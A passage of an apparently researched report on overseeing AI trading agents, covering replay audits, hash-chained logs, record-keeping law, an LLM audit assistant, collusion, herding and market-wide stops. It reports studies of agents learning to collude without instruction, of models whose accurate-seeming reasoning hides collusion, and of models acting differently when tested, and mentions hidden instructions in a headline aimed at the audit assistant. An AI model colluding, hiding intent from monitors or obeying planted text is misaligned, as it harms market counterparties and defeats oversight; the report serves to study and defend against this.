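Ren and colleagues cite these ranges, but a later version of the paper dropped the portfolio task because its totals and labels were inconsistent. Both ends of the 50–96% range and the 20% accuracy figure came from that task. The table shows the other two tasks and omits a model that never used its tools.

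| Model | Runs per case | Alerts: repeatable | Alerts: accurate | Data errors: repeatable | Data errors: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 38% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 35% | 84% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 52% | 94% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68% | 40% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 33% | 84% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 69% | 64% | 24% |

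Qwen was the only small model that was nearly perfectly repeatable, partly because it chose to investigate 76% of the alerts. Half of the alerts should have been dismissed, so a program that dismissed every alert would have been perfectly repeatable and 50% accurate, beating the accuracy of four of the six models.

The comparison also disadvantages the small models, because their decisions had to match across eight runs, while those of the leading models had to match across only three. If each run has a 95% chance of producing the usual decision, all three runs will produce it in 86% of cases, but all eight will in only 66%.

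Khatchadourian nevertheless recommended small models for work that supervisors audit, and human approval for every decision by a leading model, but noted that 30% accuracy was too low for real use. Khatchadourian argued that an examiner who replays several past decisions expects all of them to match. If each decision has an 80% chance of matching, all five in a set would match only about a third of the time. But Qwen's results show that a model can produce repeatable output and still not be very useful. A firm can use the log of a less repeatable agent's original output to prove what the agent did, and can measure the agent's accuracy by testing it on many cases.

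For *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Khatchadourian ran two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times on each of 100 cases in July 2026. On average, 94–95% of runs gave the most common decision for the case, but only 45–52% followed the most common sequence of tool calls, including the inputs and results. In one case, all three runs used the same tools in the same order and escalated the problem. But because of a small difference in a search term, one run found no history, while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases.

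A replay is harder if the agent uses a search term it did not use in the original run. The firm has no saved result for that term, and a live search could return information from after the trade.

The follow-up also found that the earlier logs were wrong about the Claude models' temperature, a setting that controls randomness. The logs recorded it as zero, but the requests had left it out. A firm should therefore save the request it sent, as well as the settings it intended to use.

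### A replay that matches in 8 of 10 runs

Suppose the firm reruns the day 5 decision ten times on the saved inputs, and the agent buys NVIDIA shares in eight of the runs. The original order was therefore not a rare result for those inputs. However, ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often the agent would buy, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97%.

How to interpret the two mismatches depends on how repeatable the agent was before. If it usually matched in about 80% of reruns, they need no special explanation. If it usually matched in 98%, two or more mismatches would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, and the firm should check for a changed model, a wrong setting or a missing input. The firm can tell these situations apart only if it measured the agent's repeatability before the incident.

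The firm also has to decide what counts as a match. If the agent bought 1,000 shares in four of eight runs and 200 in the other four, it repeated the direction of the trade eight times but the exact order only four times.

Even ten matches out of ten would not show that the purchase was sound, because a false headline may mislead the agent in every rerun. To find out whether the headline mattered, the firm can rerun the decision without it, as in the earlier merger tip example. The firm must remove both the headline from the news feed and the agent's stored belief, because by day 5 the headline's influence came through that belief. The headline also led the agent to buy 2,000 shares on day 3, so the firm should also try the rerun without that holding.

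If the agent then buys in only three of ten runs, the headline probably contributed. But even if the headline had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. With 100 runs of each kind, 80 purchases against 30 would leave almost no doubt that the headline contributed.

### Keeping records intact

An audit trail for a language model should be tamper-evident, according to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026). One way to achieve this is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before it. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing the data almost always changes the code. Anyone who edited the belief from day 1 would therefore have to recalculate every later hash to hide the change. The firm can make such edits harder to hide by regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider.

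Such records take little storage or processing time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports about 512 bytes and 48 microseconds per event, so a run with a thousand recorded events would need about half a megabyte. The paper also describes how records can show that an agent lost one of its rules when it condensed its working context to save space.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. Khatchadourian demonstrated a related problem by deleting tool calls from the records of 48 runs. The records still agreed perfectly because the same calls were missing from every repeat of a case. Comparing them with a second log, written as each tool finished, caught every deletion. The same software process produced both logs, so a fault in it could still affect both.

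In the United States, SEC Rule 17a-4 lets brokers protect electronic records either with storage that prevents overwriting or with a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of changes and deletions. The SEC added the second option so that brokers could use their everyday systems.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12) and firms to keep the logs for at least six months (Article 19). Algorithmic trading is not on the high-risk list, so these duties may not apply to a trading agent. Six months could also be too short, since SEBI issued its order against Jane Street nearly 18 months after the trades of 17 January 2024.

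It is still unclear whether prompts and an agent's memory are business records that US brokers have to keep. Rule 17a-4 covers communications about a broker's "business as such" but does not define the phrase. FINRA acknowledged this in a question quoted in *Robert Cruz Comment On Regulatory Notice 25-07*. Diamond and Sheridan find good arguments on both sides in *AI Prompts and Responses*. A prompt may be just a command to software, or it may work like an electronic message or an internal memo. Neither the SEC nor FINRA had decided by July 2026, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026).

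FINRA applies its existing rules to AI-generated content. Plyler (2025) explains that a chatbot's output can count as correspondence that a broker must review and keep. The case for also keeping the chatbot's prompts is weaker. Archive Intel traces much of the commentary on this point to one sentence in FINRA's report, which appears among practices that a firm "may want to consider".

In the NVIDIA example, the agent's software could have assembled the prompt without anyone typing it, which makes the prompt look like a command. The stored belief is more like an analyst's note, though it would resemble an internal message if one agent had sent it to another. However the law classifies them, a firm has a practical reason to keep both. Without the memory log, the reviewer could find the two purchases but might never find the headline. Diamond and Sheridan suggest that cautious brokers allow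 generative AI only on approved platforms that save prompts and outputs.

### An assistant for auditors

People cannot review every decision of an agent that trades all day, so Ren and colleagues propose a language-model assistant to do the first review. Ordinary software would keep the records, run the replays and compare the agent's books with the broker's. The assistant could read the results but not change them. It would assemble timelines and draft findings, citing the supporting records and their grades for each finding. It would use a different model family from the trading agent, and a human auditor or supervisor would sign off on its work. The citation rule draws on *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), a system that links an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks that support them.

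Ren and colleagues have not tested the assistant, but a related experiment supports the emphasis on good records. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, gave a language model 44 records of agents developing trading strategies and asked it to locate specific evidence. It found all of the evidence when the files were organised by stage and linked, 43.2% when the same files were unorganised, and 27.6% when it had only the final files.

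The researchers could also replay all 44 decisions from the organised records and none from the others. But they reran only the tests of each strategy and reused the reviewing model's saved verdict, so variation in that model's output could not cause a mismatch. The experiment is good evidence for organising records, but finding a requested file is much easier than noticing that a headline is false.

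Ordinary software can do much of the NVIDIA review without a language model. If the records contain the right links, it can follow them from the loss to the headline and then to the orders, and it can compare 3,000 shares with 2,800. The assistant would be more useful where links are missing, for example if the agent had reworded its belief as "chip makers look strong" and bought shares in another company.

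Language models may struggle with this harder work. In a 2025 test on failed runs by teams of agents, cited by Ren and colleagues, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models may do better.

The safeguards would help but have gaps. A citation can point to a real record that does not support the finding, so the human reviewer has to open the record. Ren and colleagues want the reviewer to work from the cited records because people tend to defer to automated summaries. Using a different family of models reduces the risk of shared blind spots, though models trained on similar text may still have some in common. The assistant would also read the altered headline, where an attacker could hide instructions for it. Read-only access would prevent such an attack from changing the records, but the attack could still distort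 the draft findings.

Ren and colleagues suggest planting known faults in a historical trading test and counting how many of the affected decisions the assistant finds. The assistant would be worth using if it found faults that ordinary software missed and didn't flag too many unaffected trades. An assistant that flagged every order after day 1 would find both affected NVIDIA purchases, but also flag the unaffected bond trade.

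## Agents that collude or herd, and the case for market-wide stops

The NVIDIA review traced a loss to one agent's mistake, but harm can also occur when several programs each trade sensibly and within their limits. Together, they can keep a price away from an asset's true value or push it down faster than buyers can respond. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England body that looks for threats to the whole British financial system, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could amplify market stress even if each one works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

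One such harm is collusion, in which traders compete less than they could and all earn more. Another is herding, in which many trade in the same direction at once.

### How trading programs can learn to collude

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated collusion between trading programs in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). The programs earned more than they would have by competing, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

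The simulated market extends a standard model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period, a few informed traders learn what an asset is worth and choose how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders, and other investors buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the informed and random orders. The informed traders see the price but not each other's orders.

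A simplified example shows what two trading programs could gain by colluding. Suppose they learn that an asset that normally trades at $100 is worth $112, and every 10,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1.

| | Shares bought by each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40,000 | $108 | $160,000 |
| Both collude | 30,000 | $106 | $180,000 |
| One cheats | 45,000 and 30,000 | $107.50 | $202,500 and $135,000 |

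When both programs compete, neither can earn more by changing only its own order. If they collude instead, they buy less, pay less and earn more, at the expense of the people who sell to them, and the price reflects less of the programs' information.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the informed traders' role to programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps an estimate, Q(s, x), of the long-run profit from placing order x in situation s, which includes the last price and the asset's current value. It usually places the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, less and less often as time passes. After each trade it updates the estimate:

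Q(s, x) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, x) + α·[profit + ρ·max Q(s′, x′)]

Here α is the weight on the newest result, ρ is the weight on future profit, and s′ is the situation the program faces next.

Collusion can last if the programs learn to respond to the price. Two orders for 30,000 shares should take the price to $106, so a price above $107 suggests that one program bought more. If both then buy 40,000 shares in each of the next three periods, the program that cheated gains $22,500 once but loses $20,000 in each of those periods, so cheating loses money overall. The programs can learn this rule without anyone writing it. If low profits tend to follow high prices, the update lowers the estimate for any order large enough to cause a high price.

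This works only if the programs can detect cheating from the price. If the noise traders' orders move the price with a standard deviation of 25 cents, the price goes above $107 about 98% of the time when one program cheats and almost never when neither does. If the standard deviation is $10, the figures are 52% and 46%, so a high price is very weak evidence of cheating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found this kind of collusion where noise trading was light and prices were not very efficient.

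In noisier or more efficient markets, they found collusion that came from biased learning. Suppose the other program buys 30,000 shares, and noise moves the price up or down by $10 with equal probability. An order for 40,000 shares then earns $600,000 or loses $200,000, while an order for 30,000 earns $480,000 or loses $120,000. The larger order earns more on average. The table shows the program's estimates if each starts at its true average, α is 0.1 and the program ignores future profit.

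| | Estimate for 40,000 shares | Estimate for 30,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| True average | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| After three lucky results each | $308,400 | $261,300 |
| After three unlucky results each | $91,600 | $98,700 |

If the program has good luck with the larger order, it keeps placing that order, and later results correct the estimate. After bad luck, it switches to the smaller order and almost stops trying the larger one, so the estimate for the larger order stays too low, while the estimate for the smaller order recovers with use. If both programs learn this way, each settles on 30,000 shares and they earn collusive profits without responding to each other, which Dou, Goldstein and Ji call "artificial stupidity".

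The right remedy depends on the cause. Making the programs explore for longer, or having firms use different learning methods, might correct a shared bias but might not break up a learned pattern of punishment. Competition law also generally looks for an agreement, and neither a shared bias nor learned punishment involves one, much as learned manipulation may involve no intent.

These results come from programs that trade for a very long time in a market whose rules stay the same. In live markets, competitors come and go and random trial orders cost money, so programs learning there may never settle into collusion. However, a program trained in a similar simulator could learn to collude there and continue after the firm deploys it in a live market.

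### An accurate account of a high price

Language models can reason about competitors without this long training, and they produce text that a supervisor could read. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested whether reading that text would reveal collusion. The experiment concerned companies setting product prices, so it is only indirect evidence about securities trading.

Nine language models each set prices in simulated markets with two competing companies, and eight also did so in markets with three. In each of 300 rounds, a model received its own last price, its competitors' last prices and its profit so far, reasoned step by step and set a new price. Each product cost 1 to make. With two companies, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the price that maximised their joint profit was about 1.92.

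Lee and Park scored profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the joint maximum. A negative score means the companies undercut each other so much that they earned less than the competitive level. To score the reasoning in the two-company markets, they had another language model list the causes and effects that the text mentioned, such as a competitor's price influencing the model's own. They then used statistical tests to find which of these links appeared in the actual prices and profits. A reasoning score of 1 means the two sets of links matched.

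| Model | Profit score, two companies | Profit score, three companies | Reasoning score, two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

GPT-5 had the highest reasoning score and still earned well above the competitive level. A supervisor looking for mismatches between reasoning and behaviour would have ranked it near the bottom for investigation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded most, but its text stated cooperative aims that matched its prices, so anyone checking the text for such aims could have found the collusion.

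The evidence that GPT-5's reasoning was accurate is narrow. In the three-company markets, the test checked whether the text mentioned each competitor's price, which the prompt had just supplied. Lee and Park's published scores are also hard to reconcile. They report that GPT-5's stated and actual links were both complete in at least five of six runs, which should give an average of at least 0.83 on their measure, but they list 0.59.

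High profits also do not prove that a model was following a strategy. Lee and Park did not test whether a model would punish a competitor that cut its price, and several models priced far too low, so some of the high prices could be errors too. Results also varied widely between runs. GPT-5's profit score averaged 0.38 across three of its three-company runs, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The study still shows that a model can set an uncompetitive price even when the account of what it considered is accurate.

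### What data from several firms could reveal

In the two-program example, each firm's records would show an informed purchase of 30,000 shares at a profit, well within any sensible limit. An accurate explanation would be that a larger order would have raised the price too far, an effect every competent trader takes into account. If a third competitor had the same information, 30,000 shares would even be the competitive order for each of the three. Whether the order is collusive or competitive therefore depends on what other traders know and do, which the firm's own records do not contain.

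Tighter limits would not help either, because a cap on order size might block the competitive order for 40,000 shares but allow the collusive one for 30,000.

A supervisor with data from both firms could measure how far the price moves towards the asset's value before the news becomes public. The price covers two-thirds of the gap when the programs compete and half when they collude. The comparison is difficult because the supervisor has to estimate how many traders had the information and what trading cost them.

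Punishment would be easier to detect. After a random jump in the price, both programs would trade more heavily for a few periods and then return to smaller orders together, with no news to explain the change. Biased learning would not produce this pattern, so to identify it the supervisor would have to rerun the programs in a simulator and make one of them place larger orders. If that program's profit rose and the other did not retaliate, the small orders probably came from a learning error. Lee and Park suggest both checking market outcomes and testing agents against hypothetical moves by competitors, but warn that market data may not show which agent is responsible and that an agent might behave differently if it detects the test.

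European supervisors could use the algorithm codes on orders to collect the data for such checks, while American supervisors would have to ask firms which algorithms were involved. But supervision mostly works firm by firm. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the record of a British parliamentary hearing, David Geale of the FCA said he would not expect supervisors to examine individual models. They look at what a firm intended, what resulted and what controls it had. That approach suits a lender whose customers complain, but it could miss collusion between two firms, because each would see the result it wanted.

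Members of the Bank and FCA's AI Consortium took a similar view, according to Bank of England minutes from June 2026. They said that some errors spread slowly between firms and may become apparent only when someone compares the firms. One of the group's workshops suggested that firms voluntarily report their systems' outputs. This would probably miss firms with something to hide, but it could work for shared mistakes that every firm wants to find. An FCA study of future risks, summarised by Mondaq, also warned that current surveillance may fail to recognise manipulation that emerges when several agents interact. Ren and colleagues leave open how a supervisor can examine many agents at once without relying on any one agent's account.

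### Whether agents herd

Traders can herd because they copy each other or because they react to the same thing in the same way. The evidence on language models differs for these two causes.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve System economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested whether language models copy other traders. The models played a trading game that researchers had already used with people. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

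Suppose an asset is worth either $0 or $100, with equal probability, and each trader's clue about which is right 70% of the time. If two traders whose clues point to $100 have bought, a price that reflects their clues is about $84. A third trader whose clue points to $0 should value the asset at $70, because that clue cancels out one of the other two, and should therefore sell. A third trader who buys because the others bought is herding.

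Hansen and Lee found that the models relied mainly on their private clues and herded less than people had. On this evidence, AI advice might reduce bubbles that grow because investors follow the crowd. But in versions of the game where following others was the profitable choice, Hansen and Lee could get the models to herd by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit, which is the goal a trading firm would normally give its agent.

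The game also gives each trader a separate clue, whereas agents at different firms may read the same headline with the same model. If 100 agents interpret the news independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority will almost never be wrong, but if all 100 share one model's interpretation, they will all be wrong 30% of the time. An experiment on copying would not detect this danger, because none of the agents has copied another.

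Some results from earlier studies suggest that different firms' agents could react in the same way. Firms that all relied on Gemma would share its tendency to interpret company news as positive, and firms that gave their agents the same list of top risers would favour the same assets. But the six models in the Alpha Arena contest received the same kinds of data and finished with very different balances. The danger therefore seems to depend heavily on how many firms use the same models, prompts and data.

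The Bank of England is studying herding with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. Their Project Logos puts agents built on language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers. The project aims to find which aspects of an agent's design could drive herding, according to *Agents of change*, a speech by Sarah Breeden (2026), then the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. A simulation suits this question because researchers can change one thing at a time. For example, they could give every agent the same model and then different models, while keeping the news the same. Breeden also noted evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, which would limit what any simulation can show.

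The project also addresses criticism from Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Breeden rejected this in a letter that lawmakers published in April, and said testing would focus on herding that could worsen selloffs.

### From Hall's warnings to Breeden's market-wide stop

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised both dangers in a 2024 speech. He was concerned that neural networks trading on estimates of value could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that networks trading on order flow could learn to amplify shocks. He wanted every trading algorithm to have internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch. He also argued that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for any harm that results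 from the difference between them. He described his concerns as speculative and said the views were his own.

In October 2025, Hall told the Treasury Committee that the big question was whether AI created new risks or developed existing ones. The journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point. In November 2026, Hall warned that autonomous agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). His warning is compatible with the Bank's earlier view, since the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited that month.

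Hall's 2024 proposals applied to individual firms, but Breeden discussed market-wide controls in a speech on 30 June 2026 at a European Central Bank forum in Sintra, Portugal. She said that the simulation work could help establish whether authorities need a way to restrict or halt trading across the market when faulty AI models set off a "market meltdown". She compared this to existing circuit breakers and kill switches. She said the work could also help establish whether markets are already resilient enough, and whether firms could build public policy goals into their agents' objectives.

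This is a research question and not yet a proposal. The speech leaves open whether such a stop is needed, who would operate it, what would trigger it and when trading would resume. It also leaves open whether the Bank, once it found that AI was causing the trouble, would halt all trading or only the AI systems.

| | Ordinary circuit breaker | Halt for everyone, triggered by an AI fault | Halt for AI orders only |
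|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A price move | Evidence of a faulty model | Evidence of a faulty model |
| Whose orders stop | Everyone's in that instrument or market | Everyone's, perhaps in several markets | Those from AI systems at many firms |
| What the operator has to know | The price | The cause of the disorder | The cause, and which orders come from AI |
| Who can still trade | Nobody | Nobody | People and conventional programs |

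When a single market is already falling fast, a market-wide stop would add little to a circuit breaker, which works without anyone finding the cause, as CME's five-second pause did in 2010. It could help more if a faulty model were disrupting several markets at once, or if supervisors knew about the fault before prices moved.

Neither kind of halt would do much about collusion. In the two-program example, the price moves smoothly to $106 when it should go to $108, so no price limit would trip. Stopping the programs for an hour would not change what they had learned. The case for market-wide stops therefore depends on herding and shared faults.

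### Too fast to escalate and too useful to switch off

According to Bank of England minutes from February 2026, members of the AI Consortium said that agents may make decisions too quickly for problems to be escalated in the usual way, and that this could challenge kill switches and circuit breakers. Suppose the same fault causes 30 firms' agents to sell a combined $20 million of shares a minute. If a supervisor needs 15 minutes to confirm the cause and another 15 to reach the firms, the agents will have sold $600 million of shares by then.

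An automatic trigger would be much faster, but software can recognise a price fall far more easily than a faulty model. It seems sensible to leave fast crashes to the automatic circuit breakers that venues already have and to use a supervisor's stop for slower faults. Suppose a supplier's update causes agents to misread a phrase that companies often use in their results. Each firm might lose a little for days without tripping a circuit breaker. A supervisor that compared the firms could tell them to go back to the previous version, but they could do so only if they knew which version they were running and still had access to the old one.

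Cutting off AI systems could also do damage. Members of the consortium gave the example of a kill switch that turns off an AI system but also delays payments across the financial system. In markets, the main risk is removing buyers along with sellers. The table shows two falling markets with the same totals, in millions of dollars a minute.

| | AI systems mostly provide liquidity | AI systems mostly sell |
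|---|---|---|
| Orders to sell, from AI and from others | 50 and 50 | 80 and 20 |
| Orders to buy, from AI and from others | 55 and 15 | 40 and 30 |
| Excess of sell orders before the stop | 30 | 30 |
| After stopping all AI orders | 35 | None (10 more to buy than sell) |

In the first market, stopping AI trading would make the fall worse, because buyers would match only 30% of sell orders, down from 70%. In the second, it would end the shortage of buyers. Someone watching only the price and total orders could not tell which market it was. A milder stop might let AI systems reduce their positions but not increase them. They could then complete hedges, but a herd of agents could also keep selling shares they already owned.

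Stopping AI orders requires a way to identify them. The European codes show which algorithm made a decision but not whether it is a neural network, a language model or a list of rules. Many orders also have mixed origins. A language model may score the news, a trader may approve the purchase and a conventional program may split the order. A narrow definition of an AI order would miss this kind of order, while a stop based on a broad definition could halt most professional trading. Firms would also have a reason to add a token human step to avoid the label.

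The FPC has identified a similar problem with agents that act for consumers. Business Quarter reports that institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. For trading, a code for the model and its version would be more useful than a simple AI label, because a supervisor could then stop one faulty model and leave the rest running.

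### The limits of human approval

Human approval of every order is probably not a practical substitute for a market-wide stop. Breeden called relying on such approval for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic". If an agent placed 2,000 orders a day, reviewing each for 30 seconds would take more than 16 hours. The consortium's February minutes record that human approval may come under strain as firms move agents from the back office into markets, and its June minutes add that it may not be practical everywhere. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank and the FSB considered overall accountability more important than human approval.

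Approval is even weaker when the harm comes from how trades interact. A careful reviewer could approve every purchase of 30,000 shares in the collusion example, and a reviewer at each of 30 firms could approve a reasonable sale without knowing about the other 29. More time and better explanations would help reviewers catch a bad order but would not show them what other firms were doing.

It is more workable for people to approve what an agent may do and for ordinary software to enforce it. The consortium discussed "execution boundaries", which separate a language model's reasoning from the fixed rules that carry out actions. A person could approve a list of shares, a maximum position and a daily loss limit once a week, and the software would reject any order outside those limits. Members said the technology for these guardrails is increasingly well established.

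Business Quarter reports that 46% of respondents to the Bank and FCA's 2026 survey already had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. These figures cover all financial services, not just trading.

### What independent controls leave uncovered

Some members of the consortium questioned whether AI creates any market risks that algorithmic trading in general does not. Others replied that AI systems can behave differently on the same inputs and operate at a greater scale. FMSB's review supports the sceptics for now, since it found no fully autonomous trading systems in wholesale markets and no AI in the control layer. Citing the same review, Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report*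 (2026) added that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

Independent controls are a good reason not to rush, because a price collar works on an agent's order as on any other, and a firm can stop its own agents without a new law. But these controls limit each firm separately. If 40 firms each let an agent sell up to $50 million of shares an hour, and a shared fault makes all the agents sell, they could sell $2 billion in an hour without any firm exceeding its limit. In 2022 Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, though much faster than this, and very probably caused a flash crash.

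Supervisors could prepare before deciding whether to build a stop that halts only AI orders. They could find out which firms depend on the same models, add model versions to order records, and rehearse a model recall with suppliers. They could then use Project Logos or a similar simulation to compare this stop with an ordinary circuit breaker in the same selloff. If halting the agents usually removed more buying than selling, the Bank would have good reason to drop the AI-only stop.
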